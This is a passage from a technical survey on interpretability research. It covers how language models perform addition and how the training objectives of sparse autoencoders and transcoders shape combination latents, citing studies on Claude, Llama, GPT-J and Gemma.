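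Nikankin and colleagues then plotted these neurons' activations over all pairs of numbers and compared the plots with simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". For each of the four basic operations, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The criterion was fairly loose, since the problems that activated a neuron most only had to overlap by a little over 60% with those that satisfied the rule. But when they turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on problems that satisfied the rule than on others. They conclude that the model adds numbers by summing many partial hints, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single procedure.

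So neurons that respond to particular combinations of numbers exist without a dictionary, but it is less clear whether they compute those combinations themselves. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, but a linear probe can already read the correct answer from layer 16 onwards, so the neuron may only be responding to a result that earlier layers computed. A plot over all problems shows which problems a unit responds to, but not how many steps of computation came before the response.

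The heuristics also aren't quite the same as the lookup table in Claude. Ameisen and colleagues recognise many of their operand and sum latents in the earlier study, and present the lookup latents as an addition that connects operand latents to sum latents.

### Addition as rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account of the intermediate step. It found that three open models represent a number as a position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The line and circles together form a generalised helix, and the models seem to add two numbers by rotating around it, much like moving the hand of a clock.

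On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The 6 in 36 is at 216° and the 9 in 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. If α and β are the two angles, the position of the sum has the coordinates

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

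These formulas need four products for the last digit, and the same four work for every pair of digits, so a pair such as 6 and 9 needs no separate entry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first number in a problem and then restoring only the part of the original activation that the helix describes. In GPT-J, an older open model, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Restoring the whole activation raised it by 8.34, and restoring as many principal components as the helix has dimensions, a generic summary of the activation, raised it by 6.13. This is good evidence that the model uses these circles. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks, including integer division, so it probably isn't the model's only representation of numbers.

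Lookup latents could reproduce a rotation exactly, although the model would have no unit that corresponds to any of them. There would be one latent for each of the 100 pairs. For example, the latent for 6 and 9 would write the point at 180°, and the latent for 6 and 4 would write the point at 0°.

The four-way comparison used throughout for detecting interactions can't separate the two accounts. Take the last digits 6 and 9, 6 and 4, 1 and 9, and 1 and 4. Their sums end in 5, 0, 0 and 5. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine is −1 at 5 and 1 at 0, so the interaction is

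$$(-1) - 1 - 1 + (-1) = -4$$

This is as large as it can be, and it is the same for a rotation and a lookup table. The comparison shows that the two digits interact, but not that the model has a unit for the pair. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to examine the units that produce the output.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified 28 such units in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

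The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and it writes to the matching circle. The neurons in a group write in different directions, and only their combined output points to the correct position on the circle. The model also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts this to February.

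Some of these 28 neurons detect conjunctions, but there are too few for each ordered pair of digits to have its own neuron, which would take 100 neurons for the last digit alone. Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two readings of its input. On questions about the time of day, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, so their product depends on both conditions. This conjunction of remainders covers many pairs of numbers, and producing the result takes several such neurons. In ordinary addition, by contrast, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers.

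Gated neurons don't have to obey the parallelogram constraint. Suppose one reading is 1 when the first digit is 1 and −1 when it is 2, and the other is 1 when the second digit is 4 and −1 when it is 3. Their product is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and negative for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Llama applies a further function to one reading, but this doesn't change the signs. A single neuron can therefore separate sums of 5 from sums of 4 and 6, which a single transcoder latent can't do. A transcoder for this neuron would need at least two latents, one for 1 with 4 and another for 2 with 3. So in a gated model, the transcoder's architecture can force it to introduce conjunctions that the model has no separate units for.

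Shabalin and Piotrowski examined three public transcoders for Llama and found that most of the latents writing to the addition directions closely match one of the 28 neurons and have plots over pairs of numbers similar to that neuron's. Only these latents had strong effects, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders also had a second, weaker group of latents that matched the neurons less well, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider an artifact of training.

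Sparse training therefore doesn't always turn addition into a lookup table of digits, which makes it somewhat more plausible that Claude's lookup latents reflect something in Claude. But these transcoders are for a different model, and each replaces a single layer, while the dictionary for Claude has up to 30 million latents that write across layers. Ameisen and colleagues leave the question partly open. They describe their latents as high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method, say there may be a simpler way to divide up the computation, and suspect that some of the less important periodic latents are artifacts. But some important latents in their graphs, such as those for results that start with 9 or 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

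The model itself almost certainly computes an interaction between the digits, because no additive computation could produce the right last digit. The division into one latent per pair of digits may well come from the dictionary. Testing this would require plotting the activations of Claude's own neurons over the same 10,000 problems, to see whether any respond only to 6 paired with 9 or whether they rise and fall in waves.

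### Why ordinary text may differ

When a model adds two numbers, arithmetic guarantees that the inputs interact. There is rarely such a guarantee in language, and for "the" in mathematical prose, adding separate contributions from the word and the context may be enough. The argument that arithmetic requires an intermediate step doesn't apply there, so the case for a similar-looking latent is much weaker.

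A large dictionary has room for all 100 ordered pairs of last digits, but it would probably cover only some of the million pairs formed by a thousand common words in a thousand kinds of context. Even the addition results may depend on how a model reads numbers. The models in these studies read a number like 36 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads digits one at a time might add differently.

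The plots have no real equivalent for text, because nobody can list every context in which "the" might occur and record a latent's response to each. Ameisen and colleagues expect the labelling mistakes they made with digits to be worse for latents that distinguish dozens of subtly different kinds of refusal. For those latents, researchers have only the kind of examples that misled the team about 6 + 9.

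## What happens to combination latents when the dictionary is trained differently

Researchers can study where combination latents come from by changing how they train the dictionary and seeing which latents remain. If combination latents disappear while reconstruction stays as good as before, the old objective probably produced them. If a dictionary matches the model only when it includes an explicit term for an interaction, the model probably computes that interaction. Both inferences can be wrong, because a new objective can introduce its own errors.

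### General latents that have to work alone

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries of increasing size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

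Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and a separate rule keeps the latents sparse. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes much later. If the "starts with S" latent turned off on the word "short", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction would be missing the information about the word's first letter.

The toy hierarchy of a parent and a child shows how this changes the incentive for absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has only the parent latent, and each dictionary has its own L1 penalty. When both features are present, full absorption reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ in the full dictionary and by another λ in the small one, because no latent fires there. But it adds 1 to the small dictionary's squared error. Absorption therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above roughly 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any positive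 λ.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in a dictionary of 300 latents. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general latent for female words that still fired on both names.

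They also trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran the first-letter tests. The comparison is with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch:

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is good evidence that the training objective, not Gemma, produced most of the gaps in the first-letter latents. The sparsity explanation predicts the slightly worse reconstruction, since "short" now takes up two of the 40 active latents. Training also took about 50% longer.

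The evidence is weaker for features that combine freely. Bussmann and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each decoder vector and the one most similar to it, and found lower values in the Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical dictionary, uses the same measure. Latents for "red triangle" and "red circle" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if colours and shapes have orthogonal directions, so a dictionary full of such pairs would score high. But the measure doesn't take the encoders into account, so it can't show whether a latent fires only when two features occur together.

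Nested dictionaries might still help find real interactions. Suppose the inner dictionary has separate latents for "the" and for mathematics, and both stay on when "the" appears in mathematical text. A later latent for the pair can then reduce the error only by adding what the first two leave out, which ideally is the interaction direction d_both. A token-in-context latent in the outer levels would therefore be a candidate for a real interaction, though it might only correct mistakes in the inner dictionary.

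### How narrow dictionaries mix features

Small dictionaries often mix correlated features in a single latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with one latent on data with a parent feature and a child feature. The parent was present in 25% of inputs, and the child in 20% of those. Both the latent's encoder and its decoder learned the parent's direction plus about a quarter as much of the child's. They call this feature hedging.

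The squared error explains the mixture. Suppose that the latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present and writes an amount δ of the child's direction each time. The average error is then

$$0.20\,\delta^2 + 0.05\,(1-\delta)^2$$

which is lowest at δ = 0.2. On average, writing a little of the child every time is better than never writing it. If the encoder can use the same mixture, the best value is about 0.24, close to what they found. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the latent is already on whenever the child is present. If the two features are only correlated, so that the child also occurs alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing.

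To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents represent, the old latents' decoder vectors should change along the new latents' directions. This change was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as dictionary size increased, but at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested, it was still above the level expected from noise.

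The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so hedging affects them too. Absorption gives the parent's encoder a negative component along the child's direction, while hedging gives it a positive one. A hedged latent for "starts with S" may therefore fire more readily on "short", which would lower the measured absorption rate without making the latent match the model's feature any better. This could explain some of the fall from 0.49 to 0.05.

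Chanin and colleagues propose giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy hierarchy, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the two errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step down in size. A factor of 0.75 kept absorption low and gave better results than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting and on probing with a few latents. But they show that a single factor can't always balance the errors for every feature.

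Nested training may also remove specific latents too readily. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k related features that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents for the k fruits cost λk and reconstruct everything. One latent for "fruit" costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

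$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the specific latents disappear, which is the reverse of what happens to "short". If Matryoshka training reserves a latent for "fruit", a latent for each fruit's own part adds λ to the loss and removes an error of α². That latent no longer lowers the loss once λ exceeds α², which for two fruits is half the usual threshold. So a feature without a latent in a Matryoshka SAE may still exist in the model.

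This prediction for Matryoshka training is a heuristic. The main formula agreed with simulations in all 30 settings, but the simulations compared the same two losses that the formula does, so they mostly confirm the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

### Penalties on similar latents

Another remedy leaves the dictionary flat and penalises latents that overlap. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, blame absorption on sparsity rules that treat each input separately. Their penalty takes each latent's activations over a whole batch, squares and adds them, and takes the square root. It then sums the results for pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors. For a batch of 100 inputs from the toy hierarchy, with the parent alone in 20 and with the child in 5, the two kinds of penalty give opposite rankings:

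| Penalty | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 over the batch | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two latents' batch norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |

Neither arrangement has the lowest batch norm, however. If the child latent takes over a third of the parent's direction, the sum is 7.07. In general, the best fraction is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{R}}$$

where R is the parent latent's total squared activation on inputs without the child, divided by the total that the child's own direction requires. In the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained, the median R was about 82, which gives a fraction of about 10%. The penalty should therefore make absorption small in most cases without removing it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is conditional and report that its condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs.

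They also compare their design with OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. They think OrtSAE addresses absorption but not splitting, while Matryoshka training addresses both but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. They base these ratings on the form of each objective, not on measured scores.

The details of an orthogonality penalty matter. In the family of dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues used to prove that absorption lowers the loss, the child's decoder vector is d_child + δ·d_parent. It overlaps with the parent's decoder vector by δ, so a penalty on similar decoder vectors discourages absorption. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises overlap between one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder vector. For the parent's encoder and the child's decoder, this overlap is

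$$(d_{parent} - \delta\,d_{child}) \cdot (d_{child} + \delta\,d_{parent}) = -\delta + \delta = 0$$

The penalty is therefore zero for any amount of absorption. That design also requires its top-level latents to reconstruct the input on their own, as in Matryoshka training, which is more likely to help than the penalty. Penalising similar decoder vectors has a different drawback, because a model's own features can have similar directions, as neighbouring numbers on a circle should.

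### A lookup table for words

A latent for "the" in mathematical prose writes the word's direction along with the context's. *Tokenized SAEs* gives the dictionary the word's part for free, by adding a learned vector for the current token t:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The table doesn't count towards L0. If d_both is zero, one latent for mathematics can then complete the reconstruction on "the" in a proof, so using a latent for the pair wouldn't lower L0. This removes the main incentive to learn a token-in-context latent that only adds two directions together.

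*Tokenized SAEs* estimates that in a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of adjacent tokens, so the two groups must overlap. With the lookup table, fewer than 5% of latents responded strongly to any token on its own, and the dictionaries needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction. Without the table, therefore, much of what the latents reconstructed was a component that depends only on the current token.

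The replacements were more complex but often still tied to particular words. In a blind comparison of 20 latents per dictionary, the average complexity score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Among the first 25 or so latents in one dictionary, only one fired on an overall theme, film plots. Others fired on "that" after "shown" or "found", or on "feet" and "meters" after a number.

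Latents for word pairs thus survive even when the second word is free. This could mean the model treats "shown that" as more than its parts. But a latent that only means "the previous word was 'shown'" might have the same top examples, since "that" often comes next. Testing the latent on "shown by" and "shown in" would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A decoder term for each pair

*PolySAE* turns the conjunction into a separate term. Its encoder is the usual one, but its decoder also multiplies latents together:

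$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,b_{ij} + \dots$$

Here a_i is the direction for one latent, b_ij is the direction for a pair of latents, and a further sum covers triples. If one latent stands for "the" and another for mathematics, b_ij can represent d_both, so neither latent has to change its meaning when the other is active.

This improved the F1 score of probes for labelled concepts by about 8% on average across four language models and three kinds of sparsity rule, while reconstruction error stayed comparable. The result is ambiguous by the test proposed at the start. If ordinary dictionaries couldn't represent the model's interactions, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The interactions may be small, or the ordinary dictionaries may already cover them with combination latents.

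*PolySAE* also reports that the interaction weights hardly correlate with how often two latents occur together (r = 0.06), while the covariance of latents in an ordinary SAE correlates strongly (r = 0.82). The strong correlation is unsurprising, because covariance is itself a measure of joint activity. The interaction weights may capture more than co-occurrence, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. Steering experiments are better evidence that the pair directions are meaningful, because adding them pushed the model's output towards the combined meaning.

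The new decoder has its own bias. A separate direction for every pair would take too many parameters, so all pairs share a small number of components, typically 64. Each component squares a weighted sum of latents. For two latents, the square is

$$(u_1z_1 + u_2z_2)^2 = u_1^2z_1^2 + 2u_1u_2\,z_1z_2 + u_2^2z_2^2$$

Only the middle term is an interaction. The other two change how a single latent's contribution grows with its strength, so the quadratic part can improve the fit without representing any conjunction. Training also still favors merging features, because the sparsity rule is unchanged.

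*PolySAE* contrasts its method with a bilinear autoencoder by Dooms and Gauderis, which models interactions between entries of the activation vector rather than between learned latents. In that autoencoder, a conjunction would be part of how a unit computes its output from the input, rather than a visible link between two latents that someone can name.

### Gates and linear maps

Replacing an MLP raises the same problem for computations instead of states. Lindsey and colleagues developed their sparse mixture of linear transforms partly because transcoders had described addition with lookup-table latents such as the one for 6 + 9. Their replacement for an MLP is

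$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x$$

The factor φ is a gate that is zero unless the input meets some condition. The matrix U_tV_t is a linear map of limited rank. Unlike a transcoder latent, which always writes the same direction, a transform writes a direction that depends on its input.

A conjunction can therefore appear as a gate for one feature and a map that acts on the other. For example, on the circle of last digits, a transform gated by "second number ends in 9" could rotate the position of the first number's last digit by 324°, whatever that digit was. Ten such transforms would cover the same 100 pairs as the lookup table. But they would use the second number only as a condition and the first as the content to transform, which may not match the model either.

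On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, these mixtures had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. The smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the mixtures' Jacobians also matched the original MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did.

These comparisons favour the mixtures, because each transform counts as one active unit whatever its rank. The transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, with an average of about 83 in the proportions Lindsey and colleagues used, while a transcoder latent has a rank of 1. The mixtures' better Jacobian match is therefore partly due to their higher rank, as they point out, and doesn't show that the gates correspond to conditions the model uses.

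Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method in attribution graphs. Since a transform has no fixed output direction, they trained SAEs before and after the layer and labelled each edge between SAE latents with the transforms that carried it. Some edges were easy to interpret, but many passed through transforms for words such as "is" or "Assistant". A "France" latent activated a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, which seems redundant. They describe the graphs as somewhat more unwieldy than those from transcoders. Because the nodes are SAE latents, combination latents can also reappear in the graphs.

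Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose a similar design called Mixture of Decoders. It keeps a dense hidden layer h(x), with the same width and kind of nonlinearity as the original MLP's, and applies sparse gates only to the step from there to the output:

$$f(x) = \sum_n g_n(x)\,W_n\,h(x)$$

Each W_n can have full rank. To save parameters, all of them are rescaled versions of one shared matrix. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, replacing an MLP this way raised the loss less than replacing it with a transcoder did, at every sparsity level tested. The gates did about as well as transcoder latents in probing and steering tests.

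The low loss is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Oldfield and colleagues found that training produces one shared expert (a gate and its matrix) that is active on every token. If that gate stayed constant, the expert could copy the original MLP almost exactly without the other gates. A conjunction can also remain inside the dense hidden layer, where the gates don't reveal it.

### A network with gates from the start

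No replacement is necessary if the language model already has this form. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trains transformers whose MLPs consist of many linear neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i^{out}\,(w_i^{in} \cdot x)$$

A separate gating network selects eight neurons per channel for each token and gives each a weight g_i. With these weights fixed, the layer is exactly linear. A single neuron can still compute an interaction, because its output is the product of a gate that might depend on the context and a reading that might depend on the word. If this network has a unit for a conjunction, the conjunction is part of the network itself, not something a dictionary introduced.

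In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an ordinary nonlinearity to the neurons made predictions worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, so the gates alone were evidently enough. Schug also studied circuits in a four-layer model of children's stories. Its sets of active neurons grouped by meaning, with those for names close to those for pronouns. Replacing the gates from a prompt such as "The turtle was" with those from a prompt about another noun shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective, but only moderately. The study examined whole sets of gates, so it doesn't establish what individual neurons stand for. It also doesn't show how a standard language model combines features.

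### From autoencoders to circuits

Most of these results concern descriptions of a model's states, not circuits:

| Design | Form of a conjunction | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | A latent | SAEs |
| Tokenized SAE | A latent, with the current word's part removed | SAEs |
| *PolySAE* | A separate decoder term | SAEs |
| Mixture of linear transforms | A gate and a linear map | MLP replacements and some attribution graphs |
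| Mixture of Decoders | A gate on a dense hidden layer | MLP replacements |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons | A gate and a linear reading | Models trained with this design |

Matryoshka training should also reduce absorption in transcoders, since their loss has the same form. Its likely effect on circuit size depends on how many prompts the circuit covers. For "short" alone, the graph would gain a node, because the general latent for S would fire alongside the specific one. For 100 words that start with S, if each absorbed word has its own latent, the circuit could need about 50 latents to represent the first letter at an absorption rate of 0.49, but only six at a rate of 0.05.

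Nesting would do less for the shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders, because it doesn't make writing to several layers any more expensive.
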